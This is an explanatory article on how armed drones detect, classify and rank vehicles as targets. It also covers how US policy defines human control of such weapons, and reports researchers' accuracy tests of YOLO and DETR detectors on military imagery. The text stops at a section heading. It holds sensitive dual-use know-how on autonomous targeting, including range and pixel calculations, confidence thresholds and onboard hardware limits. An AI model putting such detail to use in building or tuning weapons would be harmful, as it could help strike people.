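# How military drones identify and rank targets, and how long humans are expected to control them

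## What it means for a drone to choose a target

Military drones are aircraft that fly without a crew. Armed forces use them to watch the ground, to carry weapons and as weapons themselves. A loitering munition, for example, is an expendable armed drone that can wait over an area before it attacks. In the simplest arrangement, a remote pilot watches the drone's video and steers it into a target. This requires an attentive pilot for each drone and a working radio link, which an enemy can jam. Engineers have therefore moved parts of the pilot's job into software. Some drones can now find vehicles in a camera image, sort them by type and pick which to attack first. Militaries call the software that finds and sorts targets automatic target recognition.

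An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Much of the appeal is that such weapons are expected to depend less on communications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, supporters expect them to work where an enemy has degraded or cut the links that traditional systems may need. People disagree about how long humans will keep controlling armed drones, partly because "control" can mean different things. A strike consists of several decisions, and a person can make some of them while software makes the rest.

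### One strike from launch to impact

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy the mobile radars that serve an enemy's air defences, and launches a loitering munition to look for them. (The example is invented, and tidier than a real mission.)

Before launch, somebody marks a search area on a map and sets how long the drone may stay over it. Every object inside that area becomes something the drone might attack. *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and an area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get more input from the operator.

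Someone also decides what counts as a target, such as radar vehicles but not ambulances. Engineers make part of this choice long before the mission, when they decide which types of vehicle the software will learn to tell apart. A commander cannot usefully order a search for a type the software has no category for.

Once the drone is over the search area, the next decision is which object, if any, is a target. Detection means finding whether and where an object of interest appears in an image, and the usual output is a box around a patch of pixels. Classification means assigning the detected object to a type, such as tank, truck or radar vehicle. Identification is stricter and requires establishing which particular kind of equipment the object is and whose it is. A correct classification of "radar vehicle" can still lead to an attack on the brigade's own side, which may have radar vehicles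 nearby, perhaps of the same model.

The detector attaches a confidence score, such as 0.9, to each detection. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right only if somebody has calibrated the detector, adjusting it and checking that nine in ten detections scored 0.9 are correct.

Prioritisation means ranking candidate targets by which should be attacked first. Suppose the drone carries one warhead and has found two radar vehicles and a supply truck. A crude rule such as "radars before trucks" would rule out the truck but leave the two radars tied, so something else has to decide between them.

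The next decision is whether to attack, which is probably what most people have in mind when they ask who is in control. A person may look at the image and approve the attack, or the software may commit the drone once its conditions are met. Recognising the vehicle correctly is not enough to make this decision, because the radar may be in a school yard or its crew may be trying to surrender.

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone to an already chosen target during the last part of its flight. It is not meant to choose targets itself, but if its tracking slips from a radar vehicle to the truck parked beside it, the drone changes targets without anyone deciding that it should.

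The decision whether to abort remains open until impact, because a bus, for example, may pull up next to the radar. To call off the attack, a person needs a live picture, a working link and enough time to react. If jamming has cut the link, only the software can abort, and only for reasons its designers foresaw.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually describe the human's role in terms of a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks a target only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it after launch.

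If the brigade's operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off, a drone with a human "in" the loop holds its fire because it needs approval, while a drone with a human "on" the loop attacks because nobody has vetoed it. Losing the radio link can therefore leave the second drone with a human "out of" the loop, unless its designers made it break off the attack whenever contact fails.

These terms describe how a machine is used rather than the machine itself. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 commentary in Just Security, gives the example of the Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on whether to attack, which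 puts the human in the loop.

Outsiders often cannot tell how much control a person had over a drone's attack. After a 2021 United Nations report on the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked fully autonomously, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

Terms like "human in the loop" are informal. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision of the directive, pointed out that the phrase never appeared in Defense Department policy. The department instead classifies weapons by who selects the target.

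The Department of Defense directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. ("Engage" means attack.) An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is still autonomous, but its design gives operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before damage reaches unacceptable levels. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

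The 2012 edition used the term "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) observed, the new edition drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change looks cosmetic.

Under the Department of Defense's definition, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritise the selected ones, time the shot and provide terminal guidance. The brigade's drone could do all of this and remain semi-autonomous, as long as the operator kept control over which objects to attack. The department defines target selection as "the identification" of a target or group for engagement. Identification here means singling out something to attack, not working out what kind of equipment an object is and who owns it.

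The category also includes "fire and forget" weapons that lock on to a target only after launch. Such a missile flies towards a place, switches on its seeker and homes in on what it finds. The department counts it as semi-autonomous if the users' tactics maximise the chance that only the selected target is in the seeker's view at that moment. The missile picks out the object, and the human's selection is a well-founded prediction of what will be there. A drone that searches a large area for an hour relies on a much less certain prediction. The definition sets no limit on the size of the area or the length of the search.

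The Department of Defense does limit how vaguely an operator can describe targets and still count as having selected them. A "specific target group" has to be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The department expressly excludes a general class of targets or a specific type, such as a particular model of tank. An operator who tells a drone to attack "those four radar vehicles" has therefore selected targets in the department's sense. If the order is to attack "any radar vehicle of this model in this area" and the drone attacks without further input, it is an autonomous weapon, because the operator has not selected the targets.

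Real cases will fall between the two. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition doesn't resolve whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The operator did select a specific group, but the drones would now be deciding which tanks were part of it. The answer affects who bears responsibility if the swarm hits the wrong vehicles.

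The word "intended" in the semi-autonomous definition makes the category depend partly on how a military means to use a weapon. Just Security reports that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones only because of doctrine and policy. Using those weapons fully autonomously would require a new order and perhaps a further official review, but no new technology.

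All these definitions date from January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the current title of the US defence secretary) 90 days to issue an update. That deadline has passed, and a new text may define the terms differently.

### Four things a person can control

A person can choose the area, the class of target, the individual target or the moment of attack. A drone can be called "human-controlled" when a person makes any of these choices.

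How much control the brigade has by choosing the area and the class of target depends on what is in the area. If it sends its drone over empty steppe where reconnaissance has found a single radar, choosing the area more or less amounts to choosing the target. If it gives the same instruction over a town full of vehicles, it leaves nearly all of the choice to the software.

Control over the individual target also comes in degrees. An operator may find a radar vehicle unaided or accept one that software has found, labelled and ranked first. Both count as selection by an operator. Just Security notes that AI already automates or advises on steps before anyone aims a weapon, which definitions centred on the weapon may miss.

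A person may have to approve an attack or may only be able to prevent it. Once a drone has locked on to a target, the person often controls the start of the final dive but nothing after that.

Four cases show how the decisions divide.

| Case | Area | Class of target | Individual target | Moment of attack | Nearest US category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone | Person | Person | Person | Person | None, if the operator guides it by hand to impact |
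| Drone that locks on to a target its operator picked | Person | Person | Person | Person commits the drone; software steers it in | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that searches a set area for listed vehicle types and attacks without approval | Person | Person | Software | Software, though a supervisor may be able to stop it | Autonomous; operator-supervised if a person can stop it |
| Harpy | Person | Person | Software | Software | Autonomous, arguably |

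The piloted drone has no category because the Department of Defense directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, illustrate the second row. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted them and gave up control only at the final dive, and the weapon could pursue its selected target even after losing the data link. The third row is currently the contested one, and Ukrainian intelligence has attributed this sort of behaviour to the V2U, a Russian drone.

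The Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters from the early 1990s, according to a Just Security commentary, which calls it "arguably" an autonomous weapon under the US definition. Its task is easier than the brigade's in one respect, because it can home in on the signal a working radar broadcasts and does not have to recognise a parked vehicle in a picture. However, the signal does not show whether people are near the antenna.

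The "arguably" seems right, because the answer depends on the mission. When an operator sends a Harpy against one radar whose position is already known, it resembles a fire-and-forget missile. But if the Harpy is sent to wait over a region for any suitable radar to switch on, the operator has specified only a class of target, which the department says does not count as a selected group. Used that way, the Harpy meets the definition of autonomy, with technology that predates modern image recognition by two decades.

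Whether humans will still control armed drones in ten years therefore depends on what "control" means. If it means that people will choose the areas and the classes of target, the forecast is very likely true, and a Harpy would meet that standard. If it means that a person will choose every individual target, it was already false in the 1990s as a general statement about what weapons could do. A more useful forecast would estimate what share of drones, in which armies and against which kinds of target, will attack only objects that a person has picked out.

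Official language does not always make clear which meaning is intended. The Department of Defense requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can meet that requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously, so a human does not have to be in the loop.

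US military doctrine now uses the loop phrase in another sense. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, describes a revision of the military's targeting doctrine approved that April. The revised text describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It also describes possible future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. Initiating an action could mean approving an attack on one vehicle or launching a drone to look for vehicles. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but the statement doesn't specify which decisions are critical. The official also said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This claim is about individual targets, so evidence from a single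 strike could disprove it.

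## How a drone detects and classifies equipment

A drone's camera produces a grid of pixels, typically about 30 times a second. Before the brigade's drone can attack a radar vehicle or point one out to an operator, its software has to turn that grid into something like "radar vehicle, confidence 0.9, at this spot on the map". Most methods for this come from civilian research on everyday photographs and street scenes.

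### One frame, step by step

The software usually begins by shrinking each video frame, because a neural network's workload grows with the number of pixels. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested civilian detectors on images of military vehicles, using an image size of 640 by 640 pixels throughout. A 4K frame is 3,840 pixels wide, so reducing it to a width of 640 makes every object one-sixth as wide and tall. A truck that covered 60 by 24 pixels would then cover 10 by 4, and no later step working on the small frame could recover the lost detail.

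The shrunken frame goes into the neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions. Engineers set the numbers it uses, called parameters, by training the network on many thousands of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. The network outputs a list of boxes, each with a score for every class in the training data. For one patch of pixels, the scores might be 0.81 for "radar vehicle" and 0.12 for "truck". The software reports the class with the highest score and uses that score as the confidence score. If the training pictures included no combine harvesters, the network will label a harvester as background or as the class it most resembles.

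Many detectors output several slightly offset boxes for one vehicle. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. Because this step identifies duplicates only by overlap, it can delete the box for a real truck when two trucks are so close together that their boxes overlap heavily.

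To follow a vehicle from one frame to the next, the software predicts where the vehicle's box should appear, looks for a new detection near that place and gives it the same track number. If the vehicle passes behind a tree, the software can continue the track for a while using only predictions.

Tracks also help filter out mistakes. *MITE-Net* (Xu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a study of search-and-rescue drones, counts a target as found only once the detector has matched it in three of five consecutive frames. Suppose a detector finds a real vehicle in 70 per cent of frames and raises a false alarm at a particular spot in 10 per cent. If the frames were independent, the three-of-five rule would confirm the vehicle 84 per cent of the time and the false alarm less than 1 per cent of the time. But frames a thirtieth of a second apart are not independent. A rock that looks like a tank in one frame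 will probably look like a tank in the next four, so the rule removes brief errors much better than persistent ones.

The last step is to place the track on a map. The software uses the position of the box in the frame, the direction of the camera and the tilt of the drone to calculate a line from the camera towards the ground, and takes the vehicle to be where that line meets the terrain. This works well when the camera points steeply downwards, but becomes less accurate as the camera tilts towards the horizon. For a drone 100 metres above flat ground with its camera pointing 10 degrees below the horizontal, the line meets the ground 567 metres away. If the measured angle is wrong by one degree, that point moves by 50 to 65 metres, which could be the distance between a radar and a farmhouse. Any error in the drone's own position adds to this, and jamming of satellite navigation makes such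 errors more likely.

### YOLO and DETR

Much of the published work on fast detection uses one of two families of network.

The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family began with a 2016 paper. Many earlier detectors first proposed regions that might contain an object and then classified each region. YOLO predicts boxes and classes for the whole image in one pass, which made it fast enough for live video. Its layers are mostly convolutions, small filters that slide across the image and respond to local patterns. Early layers detect edges and corners, and later layers combine these into larger shapes such as wheels or a hull. The classic versions often predict several boxes for the same vehicle from neighbouring positions in the image, so they need non-maximum suppression to remove the duplicates.

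*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues at Facebook AI, 2020) introduced DETR ("Detection Transformer"), the first of a family of detectors. Its network also starts with convolutions, which condense the image into a coarse grid of features. A transformer then compares every cell of that grid with every other cell, so the whole scene can influence each detection. The final stage has a fixed number of slots, called "object queries", many more than the objects in a typical image. Each slot outputs either one box with a class or "no object".

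DETR avoids duplicates because of how it is trained. For every possible pairing of a real object with a slot, the training procedure calculates a mismatch score, which is low if the slot gives the right class a high probability and its box fits the object well. An algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total score. If an image contains two trucks and the network has 100 slots, the procedure pairs two slots with the trucks and trains the other 98 to output "no object". A second box on the same truck counts as an error, so the network learns not to produce one.

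The original DETR did better than an established detector on large objects but worse on small ones, which a drone has to find from a distance. The coarse grid is probably part of the reason. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the image, so a vehicle 32 pixels long is only one cell long. Later DETR models process features at several scales, and Liezenga and colleagues found that one of them, RT-DETR, gave the best overall results in their military test.

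The families have also grown more alike. YOLOv10, from 2024, no longer needs non-maximum suppression, according to a comparison table in *YOLO26* (2026). (A separate paper with the same main title, *YOLO26* (2025), says YOLO26 was the first version to drop it, apparently by mistake.) Meanwhile, DETR models have become faster. *RF-DETR* (2025) used a program to compare 6,468 versions of its network, differing in image resolution and internal structure, and find the best accuracy available at each speed. The choice of family now matters less than the model's size and training images.

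### How engineers score a detector

Engineers score a detector by running it on images in which people have marked the correct boxes. To decide whether a predicted box counts as correct, they usually measure its intersection over union (IoU) with the marked box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

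Suppose the correct box around a tank includes the gun barrel and is 100 pixels long and 40 high. The detector's box is the same height but leaves out the barrel, so it is only 70 pixels long. The boxes share 2,800 pixels and together cover 4,000, so the IoU is 0.7. The detection counts as correct if the test requires 0.5 but as a failure if it requires 0.75, even though the detector found the tank. Liezenga and colleagues saw this mismatch in their results and doubted that it mattered in practice.

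The same position error also lowers IoU much more for small objects. If a 100-by-100-pixel box is off by four pixels sideways, its IoU is 0.92. For a 10-by-10 box, the same error gives an IoU of 0.43, which fails even the lenient test.

Precision is the share of a detector's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects it finds. For example, a detector might make five detections in a test with four real vehicles. The table adds these detections one at a time, starting with the most confident.

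| Confidence score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.90 | Yes | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 0.70 | No | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 0.60 | Yes | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 0.40 | No | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

If the drone's software ignores everything scored below 0.8, it makes no false detections but misses two of the four vehicles. If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, it finds three of them but also reports something that isn't a vehicle. Someone has to choose the threshold, and so decide how many false detections to accept in order to miss fewer real vehicles.

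Average precision (AP) combines the whole table into one number, the average of the best precision available at each level of recall. The detector can find the first half of the vehicles at 100 per cent precision and the next quarter at 75 per cent, but it never finds the last quarter. The AP is 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 75 + 0.25 × 0, or about 69. When there are several classes, engineers usually average their APs.

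A published AP means little without its IoU requirement. "AP@0.5" requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while "AP@0.5:0.95" averages the results over ten requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. In the military test, the same RT-DETR model scored 29 on AP@0.5 and 16 on AP@0.5:0.95. AP also covers every confidence threshold, but a drone in service uses only one, so AP does not give the error rate a commander would see. Nor does it distinguish between mistaking a boulder for military equipment and mistaking a school bus for it.

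### How many pixels a vehicle fills

The size of a vehicle in the image depends on the lens, the number of pixels and the distance:

pixels on target = focal length in pixels × length of the object ÷ range

The focal length in pixels expresses how strongly the camera magnifies. It equals half the width of the frame in pixels divided by the tangent of half the lens's angle of view. For a 60-degree lens and a frame 640 pixels wide, that is 320 ÷ 0.577, or about 554. A 7-metre vehicle, seen side-on from 100 metres, is therefore 554 × 7 ÷ 100 = 39 pixels long. (A shortcut, which appears for example in *Air Observe System*, spreads the pixels evenly over the angle of view. For a 60-degree lens it gives about 10 per cent too many pixels.)

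Researchers often treat objects less than 32 pixels across as hard to detect. COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that most detectors train on, classes an object as small if its area is below 32 by 32 pixels. In the 640-pixel frame, the 7-metre vehicle is less than 32 pixels long beyond about 120 metres. With the same lens and a frame 3,840 pixels wide, it stays above 32 pixels out to about 730 metres. Under COCO's definition, the vehicle counts as small at shorter distances than these, because it is lower than it is long. If it is 2.5 metres high, it counts as small beyond about 70 metres in the 640-pixel frame.

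A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 120 metres in four seconds and 730 metres in about 24 seconds. Shrinking the frame can therefore remove most of the time that software, or a person looking at its results, has to examine the vehicle before the drone reaches it.

A zoom lens can also put more pixels on the target. With a 10-degree lens, the 7-metre vehicle spans 32 pixels from 800 metres away, even in a 640-pixel frame. But the frame covers a strip of ground only 140 metres wide, compared with more than 900 metres for the 60-degree lens, so the drone needs much longer to search a large area.

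The same formula can be rearranged to estimate distance from a single picture. The range equals the focal length in pixels times the object's real length, divided by its length in the image. The software looks up the real length by class, so it needs to classify the object correctly. *Air Observe System* gives a length of 7.9 metres for the American M1 tank and 4.7 metres for the M113, an armoured personnel carrier. If the software mistakes an M1 at 1,000 metres for an M113, it will estimate the distance as 595 metres. If it mistakes an M113 at 1,000 metres for an M1, it will estimate about 1,680 metres. An M1 is 3.7 metres wide, so mistaking a front view of the tank for a side view will more than double the estimated distance.

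A drone that mislabels a vehicle can also put it in the wrong place on the map. It can catch some of these errors by comparing the distance it estimated from the label with the distance it calculates from its height and camera angle, or by tracking how the picture changes as it flies.

### Johnson's criteria

Long before neural networks, armies needed to know how much detail an image must contain for a viewer to detect or identify a target. John Johnson, a US Army scientist, produced the classic answer by asking volunteers to look at scale models of military targets through night-vision equipment. He published the results in 1958.

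Johnson measured detail in cycles, where one cycle is a dark stripe next to a light one. He found the finest stripes an observer could make out through the device, then counted how many of those cycles would fit across the target's shortest dimension. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists the numbers of cycles at which observers succeed half the time. A digital camera needs at least two pixels per cycle, so doubling these numbers gives a rough minimum in pixels. The ranges below use this conversion for an M1 tank, 2.4 metres high, seen through a 60-degree lens.

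| Task | Cycles for a 50% chance | Pixels at least | Range with a 640-pixel frame | Range with a 3,840-pixel frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: something of military interest is there | 1.0 | 2 | 670 m | 4,000 m |
| Orientation: which way it faces | 1.4 | 3 | 480 m | 2,900 m |
| Recognition: a tank, not a jeep | 4.0 | 8 | 170 m | 1,000 m |
| Identification: which model of tank | 6.4 | 13 | 100 m | 620 m |

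Johnson's "recognition" corresponds to classification as defined earlier. His "identification" covers only the model and leaves open whose tank it is.

On these figures, a camera can show that something is there from more than six times the distance at which it can show what model it is. An operator or program that waits for identification therefore has to let the drone fly most of the way to the object first.

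Fifty per cent is also a low standard for an attack. Later researchers added a formula for other amounts of detail:

P = (N/N₅₀)ᴱ ÷ (1 + (N/N₅₀)ᴱ), where E = 2.7 + 0.7 × (N/N₅₀)

N is the number of cycles across the target and N₅₀ is the number from the table. The chance of success is about 11 per cent when N is half of N₅₀ and about 94 per cent when N is twice N₅₀, but doubling N requires the drone to halve its distance from the target.

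People often apply Johnson's criteria more widely than the experiments justify. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 1983 study in which detection required 0.5 cycles in a plain scene and 2.5 in a cluttered one. Another study found that correct identification of the same aircraft varied by as much as 60 per cent with the viewing angle. The US Army's later ACQUIRE model revised Johnson's values to 0.75 cycles for detection, 3 for recognition and 6 for identification. A newer Army method has no standard value, so users must determine one by experiment for each combination of camera, scene and target.

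All these numbers describe human observers and shouldn't be used as a specification for a neural network, but they allow a rough comparison. People recognise a tank only half the time when it is 8 pixels high. An M1 of that height is about 26 pixels long when seen from the side, which is close to the 32 pixels below which detectors run into difficulty. At these sizes, the image gives both people and detectors little information, and better software can only partly make up for that.

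### What thermal cameras and radar add

A thermal camera works in complete darkness because it records the infrared radiation that objects emit, whereas an ordinary camera needs light. *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) explains that contrast in an infrared image comes from differences in temperature and in emissivity, which is how readily a surface radiates heat. A running engine stands out from cold ground, but a vehicle that has been in the shade all day may be hard to distinguish from its surroundings.

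Air reduces thermal contrast over distance. If each kilometre of hazy air halves the contrast, a vehicle four degrees warmer than its surroundings appears two degrees warmer from one kilometre away and one degree warmer from two. The vehicle also appears smaller in the image as distance increases, and finer detail requires a larger temperature difference to be visible. *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) combines these effects to calculate the probability that an observer will recognise a target at a given range.

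Thermal images are generally better for noticing a vehicle than for identifying it. In a 2003 test that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, observers needed 7.5 cycles across a tank to identify it in visible light and 11.5 in infrared. The researcher suspected that infrared was harder because it loses details such as paint colour. At long range, the image may not show the vehicle's shape either. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) cites a definition of a small target as one covering less than about 9 by 9 pixels, and describes such targets as dim and with little shape.

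According to *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue* (2023), 5 by 5 pixels are enough to detect a person in the sea with a thermal camera if people are the only targets expected and false alarms matter little. Neither condition holds over a battlefield full of vehicles, fires and civilians.

Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo, which takes 20 microseconds to return from an object 3 kilometres away. This measures range directly, without relying on an estimate of the vehicle's size. The change in the echo's frequency shows how fast an object is approaching or moving away. Radar works at night and through cloud and smoke, which can block a camera's view. With synthetic aperture radar, a drone combines echoes from along its flight path into an image of the ground.

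These images look very different from photographs. Metal edges and corners appear as bright points, and the pattern changes with the viewing angle. A detector trained on photographs is therefore of little use, and engineers have to collect radar examples of each vehicle. A radar also needs power to transmit, and an enemy can detect its signals. The Harpy avoids both problems because it finds its target without transmitting.

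Combining sensors can compensate for some of these weaknesses. *A lightweight convolutional neural network for target detection in an edge environment* (Perreault, Ahmad and Czuboka, 2023) describes a system for military ground vehicles that uses a thermal camera to find moving hot spots more than 400 metres away. The paper suggests then pointing a sharper camera at each hot spot to identify it. Searching only for moving targets takes much less computation, but the system would miss a parked radar vehicle.

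### Why the model must be small

Sending the video to a powerful computer on the ground for analysis would make the drone depend on a radio link again, and even a good link adds delay.

The onboard computer takes up weight that could otherwise go to the battery, fuel or warhead. It also uses electricity and gives off heat. If a small battery-powered drone needs 200 watts to stay in the air, a 28-watt computer shortens its flight by about an eighth.

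Manufacturers publish few measurements from military drones in service. Most available figures come from researchers using Nvidia's Jetson modules, compact computers for robots and vehicles. The AGX Orin succeeded the AGX Xavier, and Nvidia has since launched a third generation, Thor. The table shows how such hardware performs.

| Test | Hardware | Delay per frame | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small YOLO model, 4K video shrunk to 1,920 pixels (Xu and colleagues) | Jetson AGX Xavier | 34 ms | 28 W, of which 10 W for detection |
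| Small YOLO model, 4K frame cut into nine slices (Xu and colleagues) | Jetson AGX Xavier | 209 ms | 29 W, of which 14 W for detection |
| MITE-Net, details cut from the full 4K frame (Xu and colleagues) | Jetson AGX Xavier | 33 ms | 21 W, of which 3 W for detection |
| Transformer on road scenes (Abdul Majeed and colleagues) | Jetson AGX Orin | About 24 ms | About 31 W at 126 frames per second |
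| Thermal hot-spot classifier (Perreault and colleagues) | Small image processor | About 50 ms at best | Under 6 W |

At 30 frames per second, the computer has 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Cutting the frame into slices preserves small objects but takes six times that long, and a drone moving at 30 metres per second flies more than 6 metres before the result is ready.

The networks that meet this limit are tiny by current standards. The smallest YOLO model in the search-and-rescue test has 2.6 million parameters, while general-purpose models that handle both images and text have billions. Engineers can shrink a network by deleting its less useful parts, by training it to imitate a larger one and by storing its numbers with fewer digits. Perreault and colleagues removed 70 per cent of a network's filters, and its accuracy on a standard set of civilian images fell from 72 to 52 per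 cent. Training the smaller network to imitate the original raised its accuracy to 68 per cent. The finished model occupied about one megabyte.

The chip also limits which detectors a drone can use. In *Edge Physical AI Deployment of Vision Transformers on Heterogeneous Edge GPU*, Abdul Majeed, Meribout and colleagues (2026) wanted to run a transformer on the Orin's most energy-efficient processors, which were designed for convolutions. These processors could not run several of the transformer's operations, so the researchers replaced those operations with approximations, which reduced accuracy by about 2 per cent. Xu and colleagues left DETR models out of their hardware test, citing slow performance and immature software for small computers. A detector that performs best on a laboratory machine may therefore be a poor choice for a drone.

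MITE-Net shows how much a small model's performance can depend on the surroundings. To reduce computation, it searches a shrunken frame for small moving objects, then examines only those spots at full resolution with a network of 0.14 million parameters. Over the sea it found every swimmer, compared with 83 per cent for YOLO models working on shrunken frames, but its false alarm rate was 68 per cent. That rate might be acceptable to a rescue team, but it is too high for an army choosing targets. Over a city, among buildings and parked cars, it found only 8 per cent of the targets, while the slower method of slicing each frame found 36 per cent.

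## How often recognition fails, and why

Like MITE-Net, other detectors do well in some scenes and badly in others, so no single error rate applies to all military drones. Most of the evidence on recognition failures, like that on speed and power use, comes from researchers' tests rather than from drones in service.

### The STORE study

STORE, a European Defence Fund project, records military scenes for testing recognition software. Liezenga and colleagues used 3,316 frames from 80 of its videos. Of these, 654 were filmed from the air at a military site in Fontevraud, France, and 2,662 from the ground at a test site near Kongsberg, Norway. The footage includes snow and milder weather with some rain. The frames contain 5,414 marked people and 5,269 marked vehicles, including T-72 tanks, self-propelled howitzers, cars and vans, some of them partly behind trees. Only project members have the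 footage, so no developer could have trained a public detector on it.

The researchers tested eight types of detector, six from the YOLO series and two from the DETR family. They ran each one as released, trained on everyday pictures, and again after training it further on VisDrone, a collection of civilian drone images from Chinese cities. The table shows AP at an IoU of 0.5 for the best-performing sizes.

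| Detector | All footage, as released | From the air, as released | From the air, after VisDrone | From the ground, as released | From the ground, after VisDrone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 23.6 | 15.4 | 18.5 | 22.6 | 13.1 |
| YOLOv8 | 24.1 | 13.6 | 16.5 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| YOLOv9 | 22.7 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 14.3 |
| YOLOv10 | 22.3 | 13.5 | 18.8 | 22.3 | 12.9 |
| YOLO11 | 24.5 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
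| YOLO-World | 27.1 | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| RT-DETR, large | 29.3 | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |
| RT-DETR, medium | 27.1 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| D-FINE DETR | 26.2 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |

The large RT-DETR, as released, had the best overall score, 29.3. Training on VisDrone raised every detector's score on aerial images, to a best of 27.1, but lowered every score on ground-level images. The aerial viewpoint of the training images evidently helped, even though they showed traffic in China and no tanks.

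The size of the object mattered more than the choice of detector. On the stricter AP@0.5:0.95, the detectors as released scored between 50 and 59 on large objects (more than 96 by 96 pixels) and between 3 and 8 on small ones (less than 32 by 32). No detector, with or without training on VisDrone, scored above 10 on small objects filmed from the air. The brigade's drone would have to detect such objects at the start of its search, when vehicles are still far away.

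These scores do not show how often fielded drones fail. The researchers wanted to know how far free civilian tools could go, so they trained none of the detectors on military images. An army would presumably train its detectors on such images, which the researchers concluded are still essential.

In another way, the test was easier than a real mission because all vehicles counted as one class. The researchers merged them because the civilian training data had no military types. Detectors lost no points for mistaking a T-72 tank for a bus, so the results do not show whether they could tell the two apart. The scores also average the results for people and vehicles. All the aerial footage is from France and all the ground footage is from Norway, so the study cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from the effects of landscape and weather.

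### Detectors trained on military images

Even a few real photographs of military vehicles can greatly improve a detector's accuracy. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) trained an RF-DETR detector to distinguish 15 types of military vehicle, including the Leopard tank and the M109 howitzer. With eight real photographs of each type, it scored 62.9 out of 100 on AP@0.5, a standard measure of detection accuracy. With 24 of each, it scored 83.1, and adding two kinds of computer-generated images raised the score to 89.3.

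All these scores were measured on the same 449 test photographs, so the gains came from the training images. The gap between 89.3 and the 29.3 in the STORE study is harder to interpret. Fokkinga and colleagues took their photographs from the web, and most are close-ups in which the vehicle is easy to find. Their detector therefore had a much easier detection task than the one in the STORE study, although its classification task was harder.

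In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) used pictures closer to what a drone sees, a set of 1,700 military drone images with seven classes, including tank, radar, artillery and soldier. A small YOLO model scored between 60.3 and 70.1 on AP@0.5, depending on how they altered the images. On the greyscale version, its precision was 73 per cent and its recall 67 per cent, so about one in four detections was wrong and the model missed a third of the objects. Their "thermal" and "night vision" images are recoloured ordinary photographs, so these scores don't show how the model would do with a real thermal camera.

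Accuracy can also vary widely within one war. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general image-and-text model, without extra military training, on 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine. The model had to sort the vehicles by function, such as military truck or self-propelled artillery. It was right 81 per cent of the time on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third, which the paper attributes to differences in video quality. The researchers had already cropped each picture to show one vehicle, so these figures don't account for vehicles that a detector would have missed.

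### Domain shift

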